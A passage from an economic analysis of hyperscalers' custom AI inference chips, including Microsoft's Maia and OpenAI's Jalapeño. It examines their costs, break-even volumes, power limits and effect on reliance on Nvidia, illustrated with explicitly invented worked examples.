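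The range of models is a bigger problem. Microsoft (2026) said at Ignite that Foundry offers more than 11,000 models, and OpenAI's team took two months to get just three running fast on Jalapeño. Microsoft wouldn't have to repeat that work for every model, since many share a design and most probably get little traffic. But the work is slow enough that a company with a new chip starts with a few popular models. The rest remain easier to run on GPUs, because most developers already write their software for them.

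Outside customers also compete with the owner for capacity. A TPU that Google has promised to Anthropic cannot run Gemini, even when Gemini is short of capacity. Microsoft would face the same conflict if it rented out Maia while trying to move its own products onto the chip. It makes sense for Microsoft to keep all the chips for itself during the first year or two, when they are scarce and the software is still changing.

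A chip owner avoids some of these costs by serving one very large customer. Anthropic brings as much demand as thousands of small customers but runs only one family of models, and its own engineers do much of the work. The drawback is that the owner depends on that customer. If a customer using a million chips moves to a competing cloud, the owner has to find other uses for them. Such a move would be easier for Anthropic than for most customers because it already uses both Google's and Amazon's chips.

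Microsoft may be able to get some of the volume for Maia without supporting a wide variety of models. Foundry has a router that sends each task to a suitable model, balancing performance against cost. If a model runs more cheaply on Maia, the router would tend to send it more work. Customers would then use Maia chips without choosing them, and Microsoft would need to tune only the models the router selects most often. Microsoft has not said that hardware affects the router's choices, and a customer who insists on a particular model would still need a chip that can run it.

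## Why the companies want control of inference cost and power

A company that designs its own chip spends a great deal before it saves anything. The argument for doing it anyway has four premises:

1. Inference is a large and growing share of what AI costs.
2. The supplier's margin is a large part of the price of a GPU.
3. A chip fitted to known workloads wastes less than a general one.
4. The company needs enough chips to repay the cost of the design.

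A custom chip can save a company money if it avoids a supplier's large profit margin or is much more efficient than a GPU. Either advantage can be enough by itself, but neither helps a company that has little inference to run.

### Cost per token

Cost per token is the cost of a system over its whole life divided by the tokens it produces in that time:

$$\text{cost per token} = \frac{C + E + M}{u \times R \times T}$$

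*C* is the capital cost, *E* the electricity cost and *M* other operating costs, such as staff and repairs. *R* is the number of tokens per second the system produces when fully busy, and *T* is its life in seconds. Utilisation, *u*, is the share of its possible output that the system delivers.

An invented rack shows how much each term matters. It costs $4 million, lasts five years and produces a million tokens a second when busy. Other operating costs are $200,000 a year, and utilisation is 60%. It draws 167 kW, like a Maia 300 rack. If it runs at full power all year and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the annual bill is:

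$$167 \text{ kW} \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} \times \$0.08 \approx \$117{,}000$$

Over five years the rack costs about $5.6 million in total and produces 95 trillion tokens.

| Change to the invented rack | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 cents |
| Electricity at half the price | 5.6 cents |
| Hardware 30% cheaper | 4.6 cents |
| 40% more tokens from the same rack | 4.2 cents |
| Three years of use instead of five | 8.7 cents |
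| Utilisation of 30% instead of 60% | 11.8 cents |

Hardware makes up 72% of the total cost and electricity about 10%, so a cheaper chip saves much more than cheaper electricity. But a chip that sits idle 50% longer than planned can cost its owner more than either would save.

### How much of the spending goes on inference

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta are expected to spend more than $700 billion combined on capital expenditure in 2026, mostly for data centres, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). Microsoft's share is about $170 billion. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said it had spent $41 billion in the previous quarter, about two-thirds of it on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs.

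Those accounts do not separate inference from training, so the evidence on inference is indirect. Microsoft's cloud business had a gross margin of 65% that quarter, lower than a year before. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed the decline partly to investment in AI infrastructure and heavier use of its products. Each request costs money to answer, so the decline is consistent with rising inference costs. It may also reflect training, because some of those cloud customers rent the hardware to train models.

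Token use on Microsoft's Foundry is growing fast, from a base that may be small. In January, more than 250 customers were on track to process over a trillion tokens each during the year, according to Tunguz, in *281b from one customer*. By July, Microsoft said the number of customers running at that rate had quadrupled in a year. At the average price Tunguz estimates, about $5 per million tokens, 250 customers using a trillion tokens each would pay $1.25 billion a year, less than 1% of Microsoft's capital spending. This is a minimum, since some customers use far more than a trillion tokens and many smaller ones aren't counted. Still, Foundry's large customers alone would not justify the spending, so Copilot, OpenAI's needs and future growth have to account for much of it.

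Training and inference are also harder to separate than they sound. Microsoft said in its launch post for Maia 200 that its own model developers would use the chip to generate synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning. Both involve inference work that falls within the training budget. There is good evidence that inference is a large and growing cost, but weaker evidence that its share is rising, because training has been growing too.

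### What Nvidia's margin adds to the price

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, which means customers paid about four times what the products cost to make. Of every $100 they paid, about $25 covered production, $8 covered operating expenses such as research, and the other $67 was operating profit.

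These are averages for all of Nvidia, but data centres brought in 93% of its revenue, so the margin on AI systems is probably similar. Hyperscalers may negotiate better prices than smaller buyers. They spent $60.1 billion with Nvidia that quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing. At the average margin, about $45 billion of that was gross profit, roughly as much as Microsoft's total capital spending in its latest quarter.

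A company with its own chip cannot keep all of that money. It still pays TSMC and the memory makers, as Nvidia does. Google and OpenAI also pay design partners such as Broadcom, which need a profit of their own. And the custom chip may do less work than the GPU it replaces, so the saving per chip is:

$$s = r \times P_{\text{GPU}} - P_{\text{custom}}$$

Here *r* is the custom chip's output as a fraction of the GPU's, and the two *P*s are the prices the company pays. Suppose, using invented prices, that a GPU costs $40,000 and a custom chip costs $22,000 and does 80% as much work. The custom chip replaces $32,000 worth of GPU, so it saves $10,000. If it did only 55% as much work, it would replace $22,000 worth and save nothing.

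### What a fitted chip leaves out

Dighe and Levin explain where Microsoft expected Maia 200 to save money and power. Narrow number formats are one source, but GPUs have those too. The network is more distinctive. Training requires very heavy traffic among all the chips at once, while inference needs only "moderate synchronization", so Microsoft avoided the cost and power of a network designed for training. It also put the network controller on the chip, so each accelerator doesn't need a separate one. Inside the chip, data that several processors need can be read from HBM once and sent to all of them, which saves the energy of repeated reads.

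Nothing on that list eliminates the memory reads that limit decode, and a GPU has to do the same reads. This helps explain why Jalapeño beat Blackwell by less than a factor of two in tokens per kilowatt at peak throughput.

Software can save as much as a new chip, or more. Microsoft said in July that it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot workloads since the start of the year by optimising silicon, systems and software together. It reported a 40% improvement in the first three months of 2026 for the models that Copilot uses most. Smaller models can have an even greater effect. Microsoft says that its own voice model cut GPU costs by 89% in Dynamics 365, its business software, and that an image model cut them by up to 84% in PowerPoint.

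A company can run better software and smaller models on cheaper custom chips, but these savings reduce how much money the chips can save. If a feature costs $100 to run on GPUs, a smaller model that cuts the cost by 89% brings it to $11. A chip with 30% better performance per dollar then saves only about $2.50 more. Unless usage grows enough to make up the difference, the company also needs fewer chips, which makes it harder to recover the cost of designing them.

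### How many chips repay a design

The break-even volume is the number of chips at which the savings equal the cost of the design:

$$N = \frac{\text{design cost}}{\text{saving per chip}}$$

If a programme costs $1 billion and saves $10,000 a chip, as in the invented example above, it breaks even at 100,000 chips. At a million chips it saves $10 billion, or $9 billion after the design cost. A company that needs only 20,000 accelerators would spend $50,000 per chip on design, more than the price of the GPU it wanted to avoid buying.

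The company also has to pay for the design before the chips save it any money. If it spends the $1 billion two years before the savings arrive, and could have earned 10% a year on that money, it needs $1.21 billion in savings to break even, which takes 121,000 chips. Each new generation of chip needs its own calculation, although it can reuse much of the software and some of the circuits.

Microsoft appears to need enough chips to recover the cost of its programme. Racks for 100,000 Maia 300s, the hypothetical break-even volume, would draw about 174 MW. That is less than a fifth of the roughly one gigawatt of data-centre capacity Microsoft added in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Its possible deployment of a million chips in 2027 would be ten times the break-even volume. Even if the programme cost $3 billion and saved only $5,000 a chip, 600,000 chips would repay it. A company with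 no cloud business and no product with hundreds of millions of users would find it much harder to use enough chips.

### Power as a limit on output

Electricity for a Maia 300 rack costs $117,000 a year, or about $1,200 per accelerator. If Microsoft's disputed forecast of 40% more tokens per megawatt is right, leading GPU systems would use $1,700 of electricity a year to do the same work. The difference is about $2,400 per accelerator over five years, a useful saving but small compared with the price of the hardware.

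Efficient hardware can be worth much more when a site cannot get more power. Suppose a hypothetical site has 100 MW for its racks, spends $70 million a year on electricity and sells $1 billion of tokens a year. If demand is fixed, a system that produces 40% more tokens per megawatt does the same work with 29% less electricity, saving the owner $20 million a year. If demand exceeds what the site can produce, the owner keeps using all 100 MW and has 40% more tokens to sell. At unchanged prices, those tokens would bring in another $400 million a year, 20 times the electricity saving. The owner would have to subtract any extra cost of the more efficient hardware, and selling so many more tokens might lower their price. But the hardware could cost considerably more and still be worth buying.

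Microsoft aims to save both money and power. On its October 2025 earnings call, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the goal as "maximizing tokens per dollar per watt". A company short of money should care most about tokens per dollar, and one short of power about tokens per watt. If accelerators are scarce, tokens per chip matter most, which would favour Nvidia, whose GB300 produced more tokens per package than Jalapeño at peak throughput.

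The evidence that Microsoft is short of capacity is strong. Tunguz quotes Hood as saying in January 2026 that she expected the shortage to last "through at least the end of our fiscal year", which meant the end of June. In late October she told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that capital spending in the July to September quarter was $45.2 billion, below Microsoft's forecast of more than $50 billion. Hood attributed the underspending partly to late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

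It is less certain that Microsoft lacks electricity. A late delivery may be due to a missing grid connection, but it may equally be due to a shortage of buildings, memory or chips. The most direct statement on this is over a year old. In late 2025, Nadella said on the BG2 podcast that his problem was not a shortage of chips but a lack of finished buildings, close to power, where he could plug them in. Shan and colleagues likewise think that OpenAI will run out of power before money.

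Microsoft adds a gigawatt of capacity a quarter, so power limits it mainly at individual sites, where a data centre's grid connection can stay the same size for years while the company builds elsewhere. Producing more tokens per megawatt lets Microsoft raise the output of an existing site instead of waiting for a new one.

### What the companies say they save

Hyperscalers seldom publish what a chip costs them. Instead, each company publishes ratios against a different baseline. The Trainium2 figure below dates from December 2024, when Amazon made the chip generally available.

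| Chip | Claim | Baseline | Reduction in cost for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 200 | 30% better performance per dollar | The latest hardware in Microsoft's fleet | 23% |
| TPU 8i | Up to 80% more inference per dollar | Google's previous chip, Ironwood | Up to 44% |
| Trainium2 | 30 to 40% better price performance | Amazon's own rental servers with Nvidia GPUs | 23 to 29% |

Google's percentage is the largest but is the least useful for deciding whether to buy GPUs, because it compares one TPU with another. Amazon compares its chip with Nvidia's, but by the rent customers pay. Amazon sets both rents, so it could charge less for Trainium to attract customers even if the chip were no cheaper to run.

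Microsoft's claim comes closest to showing what an owner saves, but its baseline changes as Microsoft adds newer hardware. Microsoft first made the claim in January, and in April it cited "over 30%" more tokens per dollar. In July it repeated the 30% figure, again compared with the latest hardware in its fleet. That month it also said it would be among the first cloud providers to install Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, and by November Nvidia was shipping them to Azure, according to secwatch.observer. Rubin has about three times the memory bandwidth of Maia 200, so the 30% may no longer hold against the newest GPUs.

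It is also unclear whether the 30% includes the cost of designing the chip. In the invented example, the custom chip does 45% more work per dollar than the GPU if its owner counts only the price of each chip. Adding a $1 billion design cost spread over a million chips reduces that advantage to 39%, and spreading the same cost over 100,000 chips removes it. Microsoft has not said how many Maia 200s it has installed, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to its own.

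A saving of 23% is modest, given that Nvidia's prices are four times its production costs. Most of Nvidia's margin evidently does not become savings for Microsoft. Some of it probably goes to Microsoft's own suppliers and engineers, and some is lost because a Maia 200 does less work than a current GPU. The rest of the system, such as the building and the host computers, costs about the same with either chip.

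Microsoft also reported in July that its MAI models get 40% better performance per watt on Maia 200, but it did not say what it was comparing against. OpenAI has published no cost figures for Jalapeño, so the only public guide is Shan and colleagues' estimate of near parity with Rubin.

### Idle chips, failed generations and outgrown designs

A custom chip's cost saving disappears quickly if its owner cannot keep it busy. If Maia does 30% more work per dollar than the GPUs in the same fleet at equal utilisation, and those GPUs run at 60% utilisation, Maia loses its advantage once its own utilisation falls to 46%. GPUs are easier to keep busy because nearly every AI developer can use them.

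In January an analyst asked how Microsoft could be sure of recovering the cost of equipment that it writes off over six years, when its customer contracts lasted two and a half years on average. According to *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language record of the earnings call, managers replied that customers had already reserved most of the capacity and that GPU contracts mostly covered the hardware's whole useful life. Herrera reports that Anthropic, for example, has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing power by May 2033, whether or not it uses it.

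That answer doesn't apply to Maia, which Microsoft doesn't rent out. Microsoft can reduce the risk by buying fewer Maias than it needs at busy times and using GPUs for the rest. The Maias would then run steadily, and Microsoft could rent the GPUs that Copilot didn't need at night to other customers.

Failed chip designs raise the break-even volume for the ones that succeed. If a company designs three chips at $1 billion each and abandons one, it must recover the full $3 billion from the other two, which raises their break-even volume from 100,000 to 150,000 units each. The delay may cost even more, because the company has to buy GPUs at full price until the next design is ready. Microsoft may have had a milder setback of this kind with Maia 100, which it seems to have used only on a limited scale. Microsoft can afford such losses, since $1 billion is about 0.6% of its capital spending for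 2026.

A chip that works as planned can also become obsolete early because models have changed. In the table for the hypothetical rack, cutting its useful life from five years to three raises the cost per token by 48%, which more than cancels a 30% advantage in performance per dollar. A GPU that no longer suits the newest models can be used for a wider range of other work than a custom chip can. However, software tends to make hardware more productive as it ages, as Microsoft's managers also pointed out in January, and Google's TPUs adapted well to the arrival of the Transformer. Microsoft can further reduce the risk by designing its MAI models to suit Maia, but it has less control over OpenAI's models.

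### If GPU prices fall

The saving per chip depends on the price of Nvidia's GPUs, which Nvidia can change. The next table uses the earlier example of a hypothetical $22,000 chip that does 80% as much work as a $40,000 GPU. It assumes that the GPU costs about $10,000 to make, in line with Nvidia's average margin.

| Price of the GPU | Saving per custom chip | Break-even for a $1 billion design | Nvidia's gross margin |
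|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $10,000 | 100,000 chips | 75% |
| $35,000 | $6,000 | 167,000 chips | 71% |
| $30,000 | $2,000 | 500,000 chips | 66% |
| $27,500 | None | Never | 63% |

A price cut of 31% would eliminate the saving, and Nvidia's gross margin would still be higher than most manufacturers'. Nvidia can also lower the price of a token by selling a faster GPU for the same price. A custom chip that takes three years to develop has to beat the GPU on sale when it arrives, which may be faster than the one its designers planned to beat.

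Nvidia forecasts a gross margin of 71 to 72% for its next quarter. In the example, cutting the price to around $35,000 would produce that margin, but so would a rise of about 13% in production costs at the old price. Higher production costs would threaten custom chips less than a price cut would, because custom chips use the same kinds of memory and the same factories, so their costs would rise too. Microsoft reported in July that higher component prices had already added to its capital spending.

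Lower GPU prices would hurt the chip programme but help the company that runs it, since Microsoft, Google and Amazon all still buy GPUs. If Nvidia cut prices by 10% because these customers had an alternative, a company that spends $20 billion a year on GPUs would save $2 billion, twice the cost of the hypothetical design. The saving would not appear in the chip programme's accounts, and nobody could prove that the chip had caused it.

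### Investors' doubts in autumn 2026

Investors have begun to ask whether AI will earn back what companies are spending on it. Meta's shares fell after it said in October that its capital expenditure for the year would reach as much as $145 billion and that its quarterly free cash flow, the cash left after expenses and investment, had turned negative. A week later, Microsoft's shares rose about 2.5% in after-hours trading after it reported 48% growth at Azure, its cloud business. Hood also said she expected Microsoft's free cash flow to stay positive through the fiscal year that ends in June 2027.

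Herrera notes that investors have nevertheless been anxious about Copilot, the product that Maia is mainly meant to serve. Copilot started slowly, though paid seats rose from 20 million to 30 million in a single quarter. Microsoft has begun to charge by consumption for some uses of Copilot, so its revenue follows its costs more closely. A lower cost per token matters most when customers pay a fixed monthly price, because every extra token they use then reduces Microsoft's profit.

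Pressure from investors strengthens the case for a cheaper chip, provided that the company would have bought the capacity anyway. A company that needs a fixed amount of inference and can get it for 23% less has more cash left. But a cheaper chip could also lead the company to build capacity that it would not have bought at Nvidia's prices. A million chips at the hypothetical $22,000 each would cost $22 billion before racks and buildings, which is 22 times the cost of the design. That spending is the part of the programme that weak demand for AI would put at risk.

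Microsoft can still adjust that spending. In the summer it expected capital expenditure of more than $175 billion for 2026, according to The Express Tribune, and by late October about $170 billion. The reduction is weak evidence that Microsoft has lost confidence in AI, because late deliveries partly caused it and the company planned to spend more than $50 billion in the last quarter of the year.

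## How far custom chips reduce reliance on Nvidia

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI design their own chips partly to cut costs and partly to depend less on Nvidia, which can raise its prices or sell scarce hardware to other customers. Custom chips reduce some kinds of reliance more than others.

| Reliance on | What a custom chip changes |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips for inference | It replaces GPUs for the models its owner has tuned for it |
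| Nvidia's chips for training | Little, unless the chip can also train |
| CUDA, Nvidia's software | It frees the owner's own services, but not customers' existing programs |
| Suppliers that all chipmakers share | It makes the owner depend on them more directly |

### Inference: more custom chips and more GPUs

Hyperscalers' purchases from Nvidia have grown by about 71% in a year, while they have also been installing their own chips. They spent $60.1 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Nvidia's other data-centre customers, such as smaller AI clouds and industrial companies, spent $47.5 billion, up 195% in a year, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia's total data-centre revenue was $51.2 billion a year earlier (Fortune, 2025), so hyperscalers must have spent about $35 billion then.

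The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre sales fell from about 69% to 56% over the same year. Custom chips may have contributed, but the main reason is that other customers' purchases nearly tripled. Nvidia doesn't publish a figure for each hyperscaler, so Microsoft's spending is unknown.

All three cloud companies use Nvidia's newest products. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, a copy of Nvidia's results announcement, lists Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud among the companies with working racks of Vera Rubin, which combines Rubin GPUs with Vera CPUs. Google Cloud already rents its version to any customer, despite having the longest-running custom chip programme of the three. Amazon's cloud uses Vera CPUs. The announcement doesn't name it among the companies with working Vera Rubin racks, but that list is only a selection.

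Google's case suggests that cloud companies with good chips of their own keep buying Nvidia GPUs partly because customers still ask for them. Even Anthropic, which runs Claude on very large numbers of TPUs and Trainiums, has obtained more Nvidia Blackwell and Rubin capacity through cloud providers. Nvidia also works with Anthropic's engineers to adapt future GPUs to Claude.

After Microsoft launched Maia 200 in January 2026, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company would keep buying chips from Nvidia and AMD. Costa (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Power Play*, interprets the strategy as an attempt to control the economics of AI without depending on any single provider. McCallion (2026), in *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative*, claims only that Microsoft is leaving Nvidia's ecosystem "at least for some of its AI systems".

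The size of that "some" is unclear because Microsoft has not said what share of its AI work Maia will carry. Peddie notes that Microsoft could count the share in requests, computing power or money. For example, a service might receive 90 short questions, each needing one unit of computing, and ten agent tasks, each needing 30 units. If Maia answered all the questions and GPUs did all the agent tasks, Maia would handle 90% of the requests but only 23% of the computing. Bishop reports Microsoft's statement that Maia will do "most of the AI work" behind its products, which could therefore describe very different mixes of Maia chips and GPUs. The statement also does not cover the GPUs that Azure rents to customers.

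A million Maia 300s have the same total memory bandwidth as about 820,000 Rubins, which would cost $33 billion at the previous section's invented price of $40,000 per GPU. Hyperscalers are buying from Nvidia at a rate of $240 billion a year, about $100 billion more than a year earlier. By this rough estimate, the whole Maia plan for 2027 would offset about a third of one year's growth in those purchases.

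The plan may also be smaller. *Microsoft Plans Maia 300 AI Chip Push Against Nvidia* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in August that Microsoft was seeking manufacturing capacity at TSMC for more than 300,000 Maia 300s in 2027, less than a third of the million in the October reports. Microsoft may have secured more capacity by October, or the million may include chips for which it has not yet secured capacity. At 300,000 chips, Microsoft would avoid about $10 billion in purchases.

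When Microsoft revealed Maia 100 three years ago, Patel and Xie (2023) correctly predicted in *Microsoft Infrastructure* that Nvidia's GPUs would make up most of Microsoft's AI hardware in the medium term. But Microsoft now has a chip that can serve Copilot, so it no longer needs a GPU for every additional user of that product.

### Training

Maia and Jalapeño are inference chips, so they do little to reduce Microsoft's and OpenAI's need for training hardware. Google trains Gemini on TPUs, and Amazon designed Trainium for training as well, so those two companies have alternatives to Nvidia for both training and inference.

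It is hard to tell how much of Nvidia's business an inference chip could replace. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) notes that Nvidia does not report training and inference revenue separately. Many customers could not give an exact split either, since they can use the same GPUs for training one week and inference the next.

Maia can do part of the work of training a model with reinforcement learning, because generating the model's practice attempts is inference. If generating them takes 70% of the computing, Microsoft could in principle run that part on Maia and use GPUs for the other 30%, which goes to adjusting the weights.

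Using Maia chips alongside GPUs creates two complications. The system has to copy the adjusted weights to the Maia chips repeatedly, or they will generate attempts with an outdated model. The two kinds of chip also round numbers differently, so the model that generates the attempts differs slightly from the one the GPUs adjust, which can make this kind of training unstable. Engineers can correct for these differences, but they have less to correct when all the work runs on one kind of chip.

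### CUDA

CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, includes a language based on C++, a compiler, and libraries of fast routines for common calculations. Many AI developers write in PyTorch, which calls these libraries for them, so they never write CUDA code themselves.

The move to Trainium shows that leaving CUDA is easiest for programs that contain only standard PyTorch operations and hardest for those with their own CUDA kernels. A program that uses an outside library of GPU kernels can't move until somebody writes an equivalent library for the new chip.

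Microsoft can avoid most of this for Copilot. Copilot users never touch CUDA, and Microsoft's engineers need to convert only the models that the product runs. The Maia software kit described in *maia 200* includes a compiler for Triton, a language that also works on GPUs. Some kernels can therefore run on both kinds of hardware, though not necessarily fast on both.

Outside customers benefit much less, because each of them has to pay for the conversion. Suppose it takes two engineers six months and costs $300,000. A company that spends $100 million a year on computing would recover that in less than a week if it saved 20%. At the same rate of saving, a company that spends $500,000 a year would need three years, and it might have replaced the model by then.

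AI coding tools should lower the cost of moving software from Nvidia's chips to custom ones. The best evidence so far is OpenAI's use of Codex to write kernels for Jalapeño, which weakens one of Nvidia's main advantages, its CUDA software. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026*, a note on the company's November 2025 results, lists CUDA with the Blackwell chips and the growing network and systems business as sources of steady demand. If a model can convert a CUDA program in a day, Nvidia will have only its chips and systems to keep customers.

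Nvidia has meanwhile agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs the main website where developers share open models and maintains libraries that many of them use to run those models. Nvidia says the purchase will make AI more open. But makers of custom chips need those libraries to work well on their hardware, and Nvidia, a competitor, would own them.

A customer who leaves CUDA for a cloud company's chip becomes dependent on that company. Every large cloud offers Nvidia's GPUs, so a customer can move a CUDA program from Azure to Google Cloud fairly easily, but kernels written for Trainium run only on Amazon's hardware.

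### When a custom chip gives its owner bargaining power

A company that could replace some of its Nvidia GPUs with custom chips may pay Nvidia less for the rest, depending on how much of its work could run on the custom chips.

Take a company that needs 500,000 GPUs, using the invented prices from the previous section. Each GPU costs $40,000 to buy and $10,000 to make, and the company's own chip becomes the better buy whenever the GPU costs more than $27,500. Let *m* be the share of the work that the company could move to its own chip. If Nvidia keeps its price, it loses that share and earns $30,000 on each remaining sale. If it cuts the price to $27,500, it keeps all the sales but earns only $17,500 on each. The cut pays only when:

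$$17{,}500 > (1-m) \times 30{,}000$$

This requires *m* to be more than about 42%. A company that could move 30% of its work would get no discount, because Nvidia would earn $10.5 billion if it kept its price and lost those sales, but only $8.75 billion if it cut the price to keep them. At 50%, Nvidia would earn more by cutting the price, and the company would save money on every GPU even if it never built its own chip in volume.

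The example assumes Nvidia charges the same price for inference and training. Nvidia could do better by selling a separate, cheaper product for inference, where competition is strongest, and keeping its full price for the GPUs that customers need for training.

It also assumes that Nvidia has spare GPUs. During a shortage, if one customer buys fewer GPUs, Nvidia can sell the rest to others, so a threat to buy less has little force. That seems to be the situation in late 2026, as sales to customers other than hyperscalers have nearly tripled.

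Nvidia's prices are going up. In August the company told investors that price increases would help restore its gross margin in the fiscal year that begins in early 2027, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%*. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, likewise reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing for that year. Custom chips may have limited the increases, and large customers negotiate discounts in private, but no public evidence yet shows that custom chips have made GPUs cheaper.

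### Memory, factories and design partners

Nvidia secures the memory and factory capacity for the GPUs it sells. A company with its own chip has to secure both itself, in competition with Nvidia.

Memory is the clearest shortage. Only three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, make HBM in large volumes. In November 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that input costs were rising but that the company was working to keep its gross margin in the mid-seventies (*Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025). By August 2026 Nvidia expected its margin to fall below that, and blamed memory prices that kept rising faster than it had foreseen.

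Nvidia has responded by buying memory far ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reports that the company had committed to buy up to $160 billion of memory, partly through an agreement with SK hynix. A million Maia 300s need 288 million gigabytes of HBM. At an assumed $20 a gigabyte, that would cost $5.8 billion, less than 4% of Nvidia's commitment. If a memory maker can't supply both companies, it has an obvious reason to favor Nvidia, the larger customer.

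Nvidia's total supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. The new total would cover more than three years of production at the latest quarter's cost, though Nvidia would use it up sooner if it grows as planned.

Higher memory prices do not necessarily hurt the case for a custom chip. Suppose they add $2,500 to the cost of both the $22,000 custom chip and the GPU in the previous section's example. The effect on the saving depends on how Nvidia sets its new price:

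| Nvidia's pricing | GPU price | Saving per custom chip |
|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Adds only the extra cost | $42,500 | $9,500 |
| Aims for a 72.5% gross margin | $45,500 | $11,900 |
| Restores a 75% gross margin | $50,000 | $15,500 |

Nvidia forecasts a margin of 72 to 73% for the next fiscal year. At that margin, the custom chip would save its owner more than before the increase, if the owner can get enough memory and pays the same price for it as Nvidia.

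Manufacturing is an even more concentrated risk, because TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia's GPUs and for all four custom chips. Maia 300 may have a small advantage, since its compute chiplets use a 2-nanometre process while Rubin, Trainium3 and Jalapeño compete for TSMC's 3-nanometre lines. A packaging plant must then mount each processor and its HBM stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring, and a shortage of packaging capacity can delay chips that are otherwise finished. Nvidia has announced plans with Amkor, Siliconware and other companies to expand packaging and related manufacturing. An earthquake or blockade in Taiwan would stop most of this production for both Nvidia and its customers, so having its own chip gives Microsoft little protection.

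Custom chips also make a company dependent on design partners, which a buyer of GPUs doesn't need. Broadcom works on chips for both Google and OpenAI, and Marvell, its main competitor in this business, has worked on Amazon's. A partner that falls behind can delay or end a programme. According to Patel and Xie, Microsoft planned a custom chip with Intel for its Bing search engine but had to scrap it because of problems on Intel's side. Google reduced this risk by adding MediaTek as a second partner for its TPUs.

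### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia's main response is to release better GPUs quickly. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, according to Shilov. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that hyperscalers put Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell took. Nvidia plans to follow Rubin with Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, in 2028. Maia 300 will therefore spend much of its life competing with Rubin Ultra, and Microsoft has so far published no comparison even with Rubin.

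Nvidia also says Rubin showed leading inference performance in a preview round of MLPerf, which compares only the systems that companies choose to enter.

In December 2025 Nvidia licensed inference technology from Groq, a start-up whose processors, called LPUs, keep a model's weights in on-chip SRAM. Nvidia also hired Groq's founder. The following spring, Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-centre computing business, discussed shelving a planned chip for long prompts and shipping LPUs for decode before the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon's Trainium3SR divides the work similarly. By adding a specialised decode chip, Nvidia has accepted part of the case for custom chips, which is that one general processor is not best for every phase of inference. It also gains a product that it could price separately from its GPUs.

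Nvidia will sell its network technology even to companies that replace its processors, through a program called NVLink Fusion. Amazon plans to support it in Trainium4, and Nvidia is now extending the offer through MediaTek. Chip designers that use it get fast links that already work at scale, and Nvidia still earns money from each rack. Microsoft has avoided relying on NVLink Fusion for Maia by using Ethernet switches, which it can buy from several suppliers.

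Nvidia argues against specialised chips on the grounds that a flexible processor keeps its value when models change. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts in November 2025 that "Nvidia is unlike any other accelerator." On the same call, Kress said that GPUs the company had shipped six years earlier were still fully used because CUDA kept them compatible with new software.

A GPU can make up for a higher price by staying useful longer. If a custom chip does 30% more work per dollar each year and lasts four years, a GPU that stays useful for 5.2 years does the same total work per dollar, ignoring electricity. This argument is weaker where power is scarce, because an owner may retire a working GPU early to free its power for a newer chip that produces many more tokens.

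The basic design of Google's TPU survived the change to Transformers, which is evidence against the argument. The companies also don't need to run everything on custom chips. Microsoft can put steady, predictable work on Maia and keep GPUs for new or unusual models, which limits what it loses if Maia ages badly. In a Reuters interview that McCallion quotes, Rani Borkar, who leads Microsoft's hardware work, describes the aim as "more intelligence for every watt, every dollar, and every byte of memory". Microsoft gets this by designing the chip, network and software together. A supplier with many customers can't fit its product so closely to one of them.

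Kerravala thinks Nvidia's protection has always come from the systems, software and supply chain around its chips rather than the silicon. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this. Jalapeño, a first attempt, produced more tokens per kilowatt than Blackwell, so a well-funded newcomer can match Nvidia's processor. None of the four companies has matched Nvidia's range of software or its hold on the memory supply.

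### Who gains if the shift succeeds

Lower costs would benefit the cloud companies first. Their customers would benefit only if competition made the companies pass on the savings. A business that pays a fixed monthly price for Copilot would see no difference at first, but developers who pay by the token can compare prices and switch providers.

Large model developers are in the best position to bargain. Anthropic already runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and GPUs, so it can use one supplier's offer to negotiate with the others. A small company whose code is written for CUDA doesn't have that option. If hyperscalers needed fewer GPUs, more would be left for everyone else, possibly at lower prices. But if TSMC and the memory makers gave custom chips the capacity that Nvidia would have used, Nvidia would have fewer GPUs to sell.

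TSMC and the memory makers earn money whether buyers choose Nvidia's GPUs or custom chips, and having more large customers would make them less dependent on Nvidia. Broadcom and Marvell benefit more directly from custom chips, because a hyperscaler that buys GPUs doesn't need a design partner. Nvidia would lose some of its power over the largest buyers, but its sales could still rise if total demand keeps growing as fast as it did in 2026.
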